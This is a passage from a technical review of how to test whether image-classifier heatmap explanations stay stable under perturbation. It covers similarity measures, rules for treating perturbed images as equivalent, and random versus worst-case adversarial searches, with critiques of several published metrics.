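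When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower the 3 × 3 score, the new version was weaker than the original on both that score and exact overlap. They conclude that attacks on windowed measures may need fundamentally different ideas. If so, the high scores may partly reflect the lack of a suitable attack. They also showed people a flower photograph with two heatmaps, and classed 70.37 per cent of the answers as agreeing with the 7 × 7 measure and 29.63 per cent as agreeing with exact overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with the 7 × 7 measure even when the person found the maps dissimilar, as long as both seemed relatable to the picture. The percentages could also come from as few as 27 answers.

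### When a few pixels matter

In medical images, a shift of a few pixels can move a heatmap from a lesion to the tissue beside it. If a chest X-ray 35 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels across for the classifier, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm, and a 5 mm nodule is about three pixels wide. A 7 × 7 window allows a shift of three pixels, or 4.7 mm, so the heatmap could move almost entirely off the nodule and still get a perfect score. Even a 3 × 3 window allows a shift of a third of the nodule's width. The tolerance does little harm in the flower photographs, where Kamath and colleagues point out that the changes stay within the flower.

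The objection is sound for small structures, but it does not justify using exact overlap, which is zero whether the map moved by 1.6 mm or to the other lung. The tolerance should therefore depend on what the image shows. It should be set in millimetres where possible, and be well below the size of the smallest structure that the user needs to tell apart. If an expert has outlined the lesion, comparing the share of the heatmap's total score inside the outline before and after the perturbation is a more direct way to answer the radiologist's question than any of these measures.

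### Comparing regions

Pixel windows suit fine-grained maps such as Integrated Gradients, but not the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and its relatives, known as class activation maps, in which one value can cover a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, compare them by region. They divide the original picture into superpixels, average the heatmap inside each one, rank the superpixels by this average, and do the same for the perturbed picture with the same superpixel borders. Then they compare the two rankings by rank-biased overlap:

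RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

Here A_d is the fraction of the top d superpixels that the two rankings share, and p, set to 0.9, controls how quickly the weight falls with rank. Swapping the top two superpixels lowers RBO from 1 to 0.9, but swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by only 0.005. The first ten ranks carry about 86 per cent of the weight.

The paper rejects a more common measure, the normalised L1 distance, which divides the L1 distance between the heatmaps by the distance between the images. In one of its examples, the strength of the map changes and the important superpixels swap ranks, but normalised L1 barely reflects this. In another, normalised L1 changes a lot although the ranking is almost the same. These examples show that the two measures respond to different things, but they favour RBO only if the order of the regions is what the reader cares about. That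 is a reasonable assumption when the reader wants to know which regions the model used.

Sarkar and colleagues want a heatmap to stay the same when the prediction does and to change when the prediction changes, so their robustness score multiplies consistency by responsiveness. Consistency is the median RBO over the pictures that keep their predicted class. Responsiveness measures how well RBO separates pictures that change class from those that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared six explanation methods on four networks, using 1,000 pictures from each of five datasets and perturbing them with noise, blur, compression and adversarial attacks. Grad-CAM++ came first throughout. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 0.41 to 0.42, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.36 to 0.38 and HiResCAM at 0.33 to 0.35. XGradCAM, EigenCAM and AblationCAM scored between 0.20 and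 0.24. The choice of superpixel algorithm barely affected these results. When Spearman's or Kendall's correlation replaced RBO, the top three methods kept their order and the other three changed places.

The robustness score is flawed because multiplying consistency by responsiveness does not rule out an empty explanation. A heatmap that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The highest score for any of the six methods in the main results, on any network, is 0.481.

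Some of the published figures are also doubtful. The paper describes EigenCAM's maps as almost invariant under noise, which by its definition should give a score near 0.5, but the scores in the main results are 0.21 to 0.24. In a comparison of noise levels, the medium and high scores are identical to three decimals for every type of noise, including JPEG compression at quality 50 and 10. Poisson noise has no strength setting in this study, yet its low and medium scores differ. An error seems more likely than a real finding, so the comparison can't show how scores change with the amount of noise. Ranking regions is still a sensible way to compare coarse maps.

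### Differences without any perturbation

Re-run variation, the difference between two runs of a random method such as LIME on the same picture, limits what a stability test can detect. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured it on 1,735 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers by comparing LIME's heatmap for one random seed with its heatmaps for four others. Average similarity was well below 1 under Spearman's correlation and SSIM, but high under a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two heatmaps. *SAM* attributes the high similarity to LIME's superpixels, whose borders stay the same from run to run and so produce the same edges whatever scores the superpixels receive.

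They found the same sensitivity in Meaningful-Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region whose blurring removes the model's prediction. If the search starts from a random mask, the final heatmap depends on that mask.

An explanation method's settings can affect its heatmaps more than the random seed does. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels in LIME made one common accuracy score for heatmaps vary about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. They also tested a method that slides a grey square over the picture and records how the prediction responds. Changing the side of the square from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left SSIM close to 1, yet the maps' accuracy at locating the object varied by about 10 per cent of its average. Two maps with a high similarity score may therefore still lead a user to different locations for the object. A tester has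 to fix such settings before the test and report them, or the result will combine their effect with that of the perturbation.

Using the same random numbers for both maps removes re-run variation, so any difference between the maps comes from the perturbation. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) does this for smoothed gradients by drawing 50 noise patterns once and using them for both the original and the perturbed picture. However, the result describes only one draw, and a clinician whose software picks a new seed each time will see more variation than the test measures. Running the test with both shared and fresh random numbers takes little extra work and separates the effect of the perturbation from that of the seed.

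Similarity also has a lower limit above zero. Bansal and colleagues compared gradient maps of the same pictures from an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and found an average similarity of 0.239. Using Guided Backpropagation for the ordinary model raised this to 0.377, although the models had not changed. Averaging more noisy copies in SmoothGrad also raised SSIM, by a factor of up to about 1.4. Smoothing the maps or emphasising their edges can thus raise this lower limit.

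The choice of measure may even reverse a comparison between models. Bansal and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each picture and measured the similarity of gradient maps with Spearman's correlation. Maps from adversarially trained classifiers were about 36 times as similar as those from ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary maps must have averaged below 0.03, about what unrelated maps would score. Kamath and colleagues measured the exact overlap of gradient maps on ImageNet and found it higher for the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.38) than for the adversarially trained one (0.17). The two experiments also used different kinds of noise, so the measure may be only part of the reason.

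### Reading a score between two reference points

Let S(ε) be the average similarity between the heatmaps of the original and the perturbed pictures. It is tempting to read 1 − S(ε) as the damage done by the perturbation. But with a random explanation method, two runs on the same unperturbed picture have a similarity S(0) below 1, so the perturbation accounts only for the drop from S(0) to S(ε). Nor can the map be expected to fall to zero, because heatmaps of unrelated pictures have some similarity S_unrelated. The most that a perturbation would normally destroy is S(0) − S_unrelated, and the share that survives is

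R(ε) = (S(ε) − S_unrelated) / (S(0) − S_unrelated).

A value of 1 means that the perturbation changed the heatmap no more than rerunning the method would, and a value of 0 means that the perturbed image's heatmap is no closer to the original than a different image's heatmap is.

In an invented example, a random method has S(0) = 0.70, S_unrelated = 0.40 and S(ε) = 0.65, while a deterministic method has 1.00, 0.60 and 0.80. The deterministic method has the higher raw similarity, 0.80 against 0.65, but the lower R, 0.50 against 0.83. Most of the difference between the random method's maps came from its own sampling.

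The formula gives about a quarter on both measures for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50. The method is deterministic, so S(0) is 1, and with the chance levels worked out above the calculation is (0.26 − 0.02)/0.98 for exact overlap and (0.71 − 0.62)/0.38 for the 7 × 7 measure. The wider window raised the score from 0.26 to 0.71 without showing that any more of the map had survived. For DeepLIFT on the adversarially trained model, the formula gives 0.55 for exact overlap and 0.93 for the 7 × 7 measure, so the top pixels did stay close to where they were. These chance levels assume that the top pixels are scattered at random. In real heatmaps, the level may be lower if the top pixels form tight clusters, or higher if most photographs have their subject in the centre.

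The tester should therefore measure S_unrelated by comparing maps of different pictures, made with the same model, method and settings. S_unrelated also depends on which pictures are paired. Chest X-rays all have lungs in roughly the same place, so pairs of them will have a higher S_unrelated than pairs of holiday photographs.

For the constant heatmap, S(0), S(ε) and S_unrelated are all 1, so R is zero divided by zero. Whenever S(0) and S_unrelated are close together, the comparison measure cannot distinguish one picture's explanation from another's, and no threshold on it is meaningful. If they are well apart, the tester can set the failure threshold between them. For a single picture, the threshold should also be below nearly all the similarities from repeated runs on the unchanged picture, or the method will sometimes fail without any perturbation.

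## Which changed images count as the same to the model

A failure threshold makes sense only for heatmaps that should agree. A heatmap should change when the model's answer changes, so the tester needs a rule for deciding which altered images the model still treats like the original. If the rule is too loose, the tester may mistake a change in the model's behavior for a fault in the explanation. A stricter rule reduces that risk but excludes more images, and the remaining ones may not be typical.

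### From the same class to the same internal state

Below, x′ is the altered picture x + δ, y is the class the model predicts for the original picture, and f_y and p_y are the logit and probability for that class.

| Rule | Condition | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Same top class | y still has the largest logit | Confidence, for instance from 99 to 51 per cent |
| Similar confidence | p_y moves by no more than a set amount | The logit, by a lot, when the model is nearly certain |
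| Similar logit | f_y moves by no more than a set amount | The logits of all other classes |
| Similar full output | The whole list of logits moves by no more than a set distance | The way the model arrives at that output |
| Similar internal representation | The activations in a chosen layer move by no more than a set distance | The way earlier layers respond to the pixels |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use the top-class rule. They compute stability only for pairs of images with the same predicted class and report the retention rate, the share of pairs that pass. In some of their conditions, up to 99 per cent of pairs fail. They chose the rule because it works for any architecture and has no threshold to tune, and they leave open how a confidence rule would change the scores.

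The order in the table assumes thresholds of similar tightness. A logit rule doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If f_y stays at 5 while another class's logit rises from 1 to 6, the image passes the logit rule although the prediction has changed. A tester who limits the change in the logit should therefore also require the same top class.

A large change in the logit can also leave the model's confidence almost unchanged. With two classes, reducing the predicted class's logit lead from 9.2 to 6.9 lowers its probability only from 99.99 to 99.9 per cent. Near the decision boundary, a change of 0.4 in the lead moves the probability from 50 to 60 per cent. A limit on the change in confidence therefore allows much larger logit changes for images the model classifies with high confidence than for borderline ones. Most of the heatmaps discussed so far explain a logit, so a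 limit on the change in the logit suits them better.

Two images can produce identical outputs even when the model treats them differently. The one-layer model above has output z²/2, where z is the sum of the pixels weighted by w, and its gradient map is z · w. If a tiny perturbation moves z from 0.01 to −0.01, the output stays the same, but every score in the map changes sign. The map still correctly describes the model's slope. A rule that compares z instead of the output could catch this case.

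Even when two images produce identical activations at a chosen layer, their gradient maps can differ. By the chain rule, a gradient map combines the layer's sensitivity to the pixels with the logit's sensitivity to the layer. Identical activations make the second part identical, but the first can still differ. Because the choice of layer matters, a tester who treats images with matching activations as the same has to report which layer they used.

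### Models that return no label

Some vision models return an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. These models have no top class to preserve, so the tester has to decide what the heatmap explains and hold that fixed. If it explains how well a photograph matches the caption "a dog", the tester can use the similarity between picture and caption in place of the logit. If it explains a search result, the tester can require the search to return the same pictures. If it explains the embedding as a whole, the tester can limit how much the embedding changes.

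Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, offer three measures of how far an embedding moves when the image changes. They don't study explanations, but two of the measures can easily be adapted into a rule for which changed images count as the same. Both use embeddings scaled to length 1. The first is (1 − cosine)/2, where cosine is the smallest cosine similarity between any two versions of a picture. The second is half the largest Euclidean distance between any two versions, which equals the square root of the first. A cosine of 0.95 therefore gives 0.025 on the first measure and 0.158 on the second, so a threshold means little unless the report names the measure.

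The third measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the versions of a picture. Because it describes a picture together with a whole range of perturbations, it is better suited to choosing which pictures or ranges to include than to judging a single altered copy. Liu and colleagues tested six models from the CLIP and DINO v2 families with nine common kinds of change. The average accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings varied roughly linearly with these measures. A tester can therefore set the limit by finding how far the embeddings can move before the later program becomes less accurate.

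### Two networks that agree exactly

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a case in which nobody can attribute a changed heatmap to a changed output. They add a constant image m to every picture and adjust a second network to cancel it. A neuron in the first layer of the original network computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. In the second network, the bias is b − w·m, so the neuron computes

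w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Both networks therefore have the same activations from the first layer onwards, the same outputs and the same gradients. The pair satisfies every rule in the table above.

The experiment used two networks. The first had three layers of 1,024 neurons and was trained on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same digits with values from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate. Another test used a checkerboard as the constant image. The table includes four methods not mentioned earlier. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. PatternNet and PatternAttribution use patterns learned from the data.

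| Method | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient × input | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero reference | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Same map | Changed |
| LRP | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages. In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to compute a constant image that would make the cat appear in the heatmap of a digit. Gradient × input, LRP and both versions of Integrated Gradients then showed a cat as the explanation for the digit, but PatternAttribution did not.

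Gradient × input fails because it gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is 0. MNIST digits are white strokes on black. In the first network's input, the background is 0, so only the strokes can appear in the map. In the second's, the strokes are 0 and the background is −1, so only the background can appear. The two maps have almost no marked pixels in common, although the networks do the same thing.

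For Integrated Gradients, the mismatch comes more from the reference image than from the method. An all-zero reference is black in the first network and white in the second, so one map shows what distinguishes the digit from black and the other shows what distinguishes it from white. If the tester also adds m to the reference, the difference between the input and the reference stays the same, and so do the gradients along the path. The maps then match for any constant image m, including the checkerboard and the cat. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to counter the shift would fix the problem for many of the methods, but would not protect them against every possible transformation.

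For ImageNet classifiers, an all-zero reference image is black if testers set the values to zero before the usual normalisation, but has the dataset's average colour if they do so afterwards. Two testers who both report a "zero reference" may therefore get different heatmaps from the same model.

### Dividing by the change in the model

To avoid choosing a cut-off, a tester can also divide the change in the heatmap by the change in the model's response. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines three such ratios. Each is maximized over altered inputs near x that keep the predicted class, and a higher value means a less stable explanation.

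- Relative input stability: RIS = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)
- Relative representation stability: RRS = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖, ε_min)
- Relative output stability: ROS = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min)

L(x) is the activations in a chosen layer, and h(x) is the logits. The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, so the numerator measures the relative change in each score. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero.

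Agarwal and colleagues motivate RRS with a small network that separates two rings of points. All the perturbed points kept their class, so the top-class rule would have counted them as unchanged, but the activations for some of them resembled those of the other class. A change in the explanation may be correct for those points, and RRS allows for this because its denominator grows with the change in activations.

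They tested seven explanation methods, including randomly assigned scores as a control, on three tables of personal data about credit, bail and income. For each dataset, they perturbed 100 records 50 times each. SmoothGrad was the most stable, ahead of the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average. They did not test images, and the formulas need changes for heatmaps. Many pixels have scores close to zero, where a tiny shift is a huge relative change, and a black pixel makes the denominator of RIS undefined. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* avoids both problems by dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the whole map or picture. Its formula also omits the condition on the class, so its RIS is a different measure from the original.

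ROS has a more serious weakness. When the output barely moves, the denominator is tiny and the score becomes enormous, as these invented cases show:

| Relative change in the map | Change in the logits | ROS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0, with ε_min = 0.000001 | 10,000 |

Under ROS, a 1 per cent change in the map, which no user would notice, can score far worse than a 50 per cent change if the perturbation behind it barely changes the logits. Because ROS takes the maximum over all perturbations, a single perturbation of this kind can decide the result. If the logits don't change at all, the score depends on the arbitrary constant ε_min.

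Perturbations that leave the output nearly unchanged deserve close examination, because an explanation then has the least reason to change. This is an argument for the ratio, but a small output change doesn't make a trivial change in the map serious. ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 10 divides ROS by 10 without changing any predicted class or the relative change in a gradient map. Using the output change only to decide which perturbations to include, and then reporting the change in the map separately, avoids these problems.

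### Generating pictures with similar logits

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues take that approach in *Rethinking Robustness*. They count x′ as similar to x if

|f_y(x) − f_y(x′)| ≤ t and ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

(The paper uses δ for t, but δ already stands for the perturbation here.) Its score, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between the heatmap of x and the heatmaps of similar pictures. Lower scores are better.

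Their case against plain noise is based partly on one image. When they added uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to each value, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At ±0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. The model was similarly sensitive to Gaussian noise, classifying only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly at σ = 0.04. A top-class filter would retain half the copies at the smaller uniform noise budget but only 15 per cent at a budget a fifth larger. If the model responded linearly and had only one rival class, symmetric noise could flip at most half of the copies. The higher rate at ±0.06 suggests that the noise itself pushes this model towards another class, and that the surviving copies are unusual.

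Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce similar images without having to choose a noise level. The GAN's generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of the single image under test, so the generator learns to imitate that image. The generator's training objective also includes terms for the logit and the class. Each image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

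The experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained model for each. On CIFAR-10, the two models were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both models. An older sensitivity measure, which compares a picture's heatmap with those of nearby training pictures, ranked them differently, placing Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the badly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures weaknesses of the explanation method rather than of the model.

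A constant ranking is weak evidence for that. OSR uses raw L2 distance, so a method that produces larger scores tends to get a worse result whatever the model. It is also unclear whether the ranking should stay the same, since Elangovan and Ting found that stability depends on the pairing of method and model. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest faithfulness of the methods tested, so a good OSR doesn't make a method a good choice.

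The similarity rule is also less strict than it appears. The generated pictures shown have t = 5, and a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit, with the other logits unchanged, divides the odds of that class by about 148. A probability of 99.9 per cent would drop to 87 per cent, and one of 99 per cent to 40 per cent. The GAN's extra term for the class is meant to keep the predicted class from changing, but large changes in confidence remain possible.

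### Does the score depend on the generator?

OSR is an average, and the two inequalities don't determine how often each similar picture should count. The GAN determines that. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator produces some near-copies of the original and some pictures with larger changes, all within the permitted limits:

| | Map distance for near-copies | Map distance for larger changes | OSR with 90% near-copies | OSR with 50% near-copies |
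|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Switching generators changes Method A from the more stable method to the less stable one, even though the model, picture and limits stay the same. At the extreme, a generator that always returns the original gives every deterministic method a perfect score of zero. This could plausibly happen because the discriminator receives only copies of the original and rewards exact imitation.

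The logit term pulls the generator away from the original, but its published formula doesn't match the stated aim. The penalty is largest when the logit stays the same or rises, shrinks as the logit falls, and reaches zero once the fall is t or more. With t = 5, the penalty is 5 for an unchanged logit and 0 for a fall of 8. The term therefore pushes the logit to fall by t and doesn't stop it from falling further. The formula also contains no limit ρ on the distance between pictures. Kiourti and colleagues nevertheless report generated pictures whose logits lie at various distances within the limit t, so the other terms may keep the logits from falling too far, or the code may differ from the formula.

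The experiments compare models and explanation methods but not generators, so how much OSR varies with the generator is unknown. Testing this by training five GANs with different random seeds for each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures would take between six and seven hours at the reported speed. If the ranking of methods changed with the seed or with the weight given to the logit term, the ranking would reflect the generator as well as the methods. Rejecting generated pictures that break either limit would at least ensure that the score matches its definition.

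### When the unstable pictures drop out

Any rule that excludes pictures can distort the average, because the excluded pictures are rarely a random sample. For example, a model might classify 60 of 100 pictures with confidence, while the other 40 lie near the decision boundary. A larger budget might then reduce the similarity of every heatmap by 0.1 and flip the class of the 40 borderline pictures.

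| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 60 confident pictures | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 40 borderline pictures | 0.50 | 0.40, but excluded |
| Mean over all 100 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reported mean | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Retention rate | 100% | 60% |

The reported mean rises from 0.74 to 0.80 even though every picture's score fell. The pictures that remain started at 0.90, which is 0.16 above the original mean, and then lost 0.10. The net gain of 0.06 comes from the change in which pictures are counted, not from better explanations.

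The same effect can mislead a comparison between models. Suppose a second classifier produces identical heatmaps but keeps the same predicted class for all 100 pictures at the larger budget. Its score is 0.64, so the first classifier, which changes its predictions more often, appears to have more stable explanations. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if the pictures whose predicted class changes have stable heatmaps. Stricter rules usually make the problem larger because they exclude more pictures.

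The main remedy is to use the same pictures at every budget, keeping only those that pass the rule at all of them. In the example, this leaves the 60 confident pictures, and their mean correctly falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If two models are compared, the pictures have to pass with both. The reference values S(0) and S_unrelated should come from the same set. The result then describes only pictures that the model classifies confidently, and if the largest budget changes the prediction for nearly every picture, too few may be left for a useful result. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* therefore marks scores with a retention rate below 0.1 per cent as unreliable.

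If testers publish the retention rate at each budget, readers can work out how much the excluded pictures could change the average similarity. If 60 of 100 pictures are retained and their average similarity is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean over all 100 must lie between 0.48 and 0.88. A tester can narrow this range by also computing the original class's heatmap for pictures whose prediction has flipped, and reporting those pictures as a separate group.

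Another way to keep every image is to shrink the perturbation until the model predicts the original class again, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* does after its search. A borderline image then stays in the average, but the tester may have changed it by only a fraction of the stated budget, which can make its explanation look stable. Reports of these scores need to include the actual perturbation sizes.

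## Random sampling, worst-case search and proof within the same budget

A tester who has fixed the kind of change, the budget, the comparison measure and the rule for the prediction still has to decide which of the permitted images to examine. Nobody can try them all, because with a budget ε of 8 grey levels per value, most of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 picture can each take 17 levels independently. The tester can draw a few images at random, search for the most damaging one, or try to prove that no damaging one exists. Testers might report the same ε for all three tests, even though one explanation can pass the random test, fail the search and leave the proof attempt inconclusive.

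| Test | Unfavourable result | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Typical changes damage the map, at roughly the observed rate | Damaging changes are probably uncommon |
| Worst-case search | At least one damaging change exists | Either none exists or the search missed it |
| Proof | Either a damaging change exists or the proof technique is too weak | No permitted change does the damage |

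### What random samples can tell

The local Lipschitz estimate (the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use) and the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues are both defined as maxima over every image within the budget, but in practice both are computed from a small number of images. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random images around each picture, within an L∞ radius of 0.1. They first scaled every map to length 1, so a distance of 0 means identical maps, 1.41 means unrelated ones and 2 is the maximum. On ImageNet, gradient × input averaged 1.16 and Integrated Gradients 0.93. Adding SmoothGrad lowered these to 0.59 and 0.48.

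Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose images by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far and uses it to pick the next image. LIME came out least stable even though it had the shortest search. The short search does not weaken this result, because a longer one could not have lowered the maximum found for LIME. LIME's randomness might weaken it, because two runs on nearly identical images differ by chance, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the images gives a very large ratio.

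Suppose a tester draws 50 random images from the norm ball and the heatmap passes on every one. If a share p of the images in the ball would fail, the chance of 50 passes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of the images in the ball fail. A thousand passes would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. These figures are useful if the random images resemble the noise that users will meet. They don't limit the largest possible change in the heatmap, because the failing images could make up only a billionth of the ball and still have completely different heatmaps.

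### Why random noise misses the worst direction

A short calculation shows how large the gap between typical and worst can be. For small changes, most heatmaps respond almost linearly:

E(x + δ) − E(x) ≈ Jδ

Here J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each pixel value. It has d perpendicular input directions, and it stretches a change along each one by a factor called a singular value. Suppose that k of these directions have the same factor s and the rest have a factor of 0, so the heatmap responds to changes in only k directions.

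The worst perturbation of L2 length r lies entirely within those k directions and changes the map by s·r. A random perturbation of the same length spreads itself over all d directions. On average, only a share k/d of its squared length falls in the k directions that matter, so it typically changes the map by s·r·√(k/d). The worst direction therefore beats a random one by a factor of

√(d/k).

For d = 150,528 and k = 100, this factor is about 39. It would be 388 if the map responded to a single direction, and only a map that responds equally to every direction has no gap. Drawing more samples hardly helps. With k = 100, the most damaging of 50 random perturbations would still fall short of the worst case by a factor of about 33, and the most damaging of a million by about 29.

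Real explanations have unequal singular values and stop responding linearly at larger budgets, so 39 is only an illustration. The gap also shrinks when random noise alone ruins the map. Yeh and colleagues found an average distance of 1.16 for gradient × input on a scale that ends at 2, so a search could have raised that average by a factor of about 1.7 at most. A random test is therefore most likely to mislead at budgets where random noise does little damage.

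### Searching for the worst permitted change

A worst-case search treats the stability test as an optimisation problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, stated it in this form:

maximise D(E(x), E(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x.

They tried three versions of D. The first increases as the original top pixels lose importance, the second as the heatmap's centre of mass shifts, and the third as importance becomes concentrated in a region that the tester picks. With the third, they moved the explanation for a photograph of a trailer truck onto the cloud above it, while the classifier still recognised the truck.

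Ghorbani and colleagues' main experiment compared the first two versions with a random baseline that moves every value up or down by ε. It used 512 ImageNet photographs, a small classifier called SqueezeNet, and maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. After random changes of ε = 8 grey levels, on average less than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. At equal budgets, they found the optimised changes "far more effective" on both top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation. The predicted class never changed, and the confidence hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

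Top-1,000 overlap probably understates the difference between random and optimised changes, because random noise had already removed most of the overlap. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of mass moved, which best matched their own impression of the visual change. Random noise changed small areas of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. Kamath and colleagues similarly found that most pixels displaced from the top set by random noise have a new top pixel nearby. Optimised changes can move the whole heatmap to another part of the picture, which is the failure a user would care about.

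The paper also explains why large pictures are more vulnerable, using the one-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩). With n weights of size m, an L∞ perturbation whose signs match those of the weights changes the weighted sum by εmn. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel and the change is only about εm√n. Matching the signs therefore makes the change about √n times larger, or 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour picture. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for the small CIFAR-10 pictures were more stable than those for ImageNet.

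In the one-layer model, the perturbation that changes the map most also changes the class score most, so a rule that limits changes to the prediction would also limit changes to the map. This doesn't hold for deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most changes the map with the one that most changes the class score for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described them as orthogonal, so a search can change the map with little effect on the prediction.

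### Curvature, and why ReLU networks stall a search

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a search can even give a picture a heatmap of the tester's choosing. They minimised

‖E(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where g is the network's full output and γ controls how firmly the search holds it in place. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. The main experiment covered six explanation methods, with 100 ImageNet pictures each, on a classifier called VGG-16. Every picture kept its class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The objective has no fixed budget, however. The changes were hardly visible, but the experiment does not establish how small an ε would have sufficed.

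Their geometric explanation is that all pictures producing the same logit form a surface in the space of possible pictures, and the gradient map at any picture is perpendicular to that surface. A step along the surface therefore changes the map's direction only where the surface curves. On a sphere of radius 0.1, for example, a step of 0.157 along the surface turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees, enough to make the two gradient maps unrelated.

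Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for gradient maps scaled to length 1. The maps of two pictures on the surface differ by at most the largest curvature nearby multiplied by the length of the shortest path between the pictures along the surface. An L2 budget limits only the straight-line distance between the pictures, and the path can be much longer. A small ε therefore guarantees a small change in the map only if the curvature is also small.

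The search can also fail for lack of curvature. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A network of such units is made of flat pieces, and the gradient map is constant within each piece, so a search that follows the slope of D finds a slope of zero and stalls. A tester who overlooks this may mistake the unchanged heatmap for evidence of stability.

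Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both solve the problem by replacing ReLU, during the search only, with softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

This smooth curve approaches ReLU as β grows. They then compute the heatmap of the final perturbed image with the original ReLU network. A tester has to include this step, because a change that affects only the smoothed copy is not evidence about the model that people use.

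### How a weak search resembles stability

A search finds only the most damaging image among those it tries, so a poor search makes any explanation look stable. The simplest weakness is running too few steps. If each step changes a pixel value by at most half a grey level, ten steps can change it by at most 5 levels, and reporting a budget of 8 overstates the test. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps.

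The result also depends on where the search starts. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum when a higher one lies elsewhere in the norm ball, so several random starts are safer than one. Starting exactly at the original image can be the worst choice. The squared distance between the two explanation maps is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero and the search does not move.

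Worst-case search is harder when the explanation method is itself random. If SmoothGrad draws fresh noise at every step, the gradient guiding the search changes each time, so the search moves partly at random. If the tester fixes one noise pattern, the search may find a perturbation that damages the map only for that pattern. Averaging over many patterns during the search reduces both problems. The tester then has to score the final image with new seeds, because keeping the worst of many noisy scores would exaggerate the instability.

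Unequal search effort can distort a comparison between methods. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing explanations with a softplus network of low β and found these smoothed explanations much harder to manipulate than the originals. But five of the six searches against the original methods ran for 1,500 iterations, while five of the six against the smoothed versions ran for only 200 or 500. The conclusion is probably right, because the bound predicts that smoothing helps and SmoothGrad also resisted searches of 1,500 iterations. However, the shorter searches may account for part of the measured improvement.

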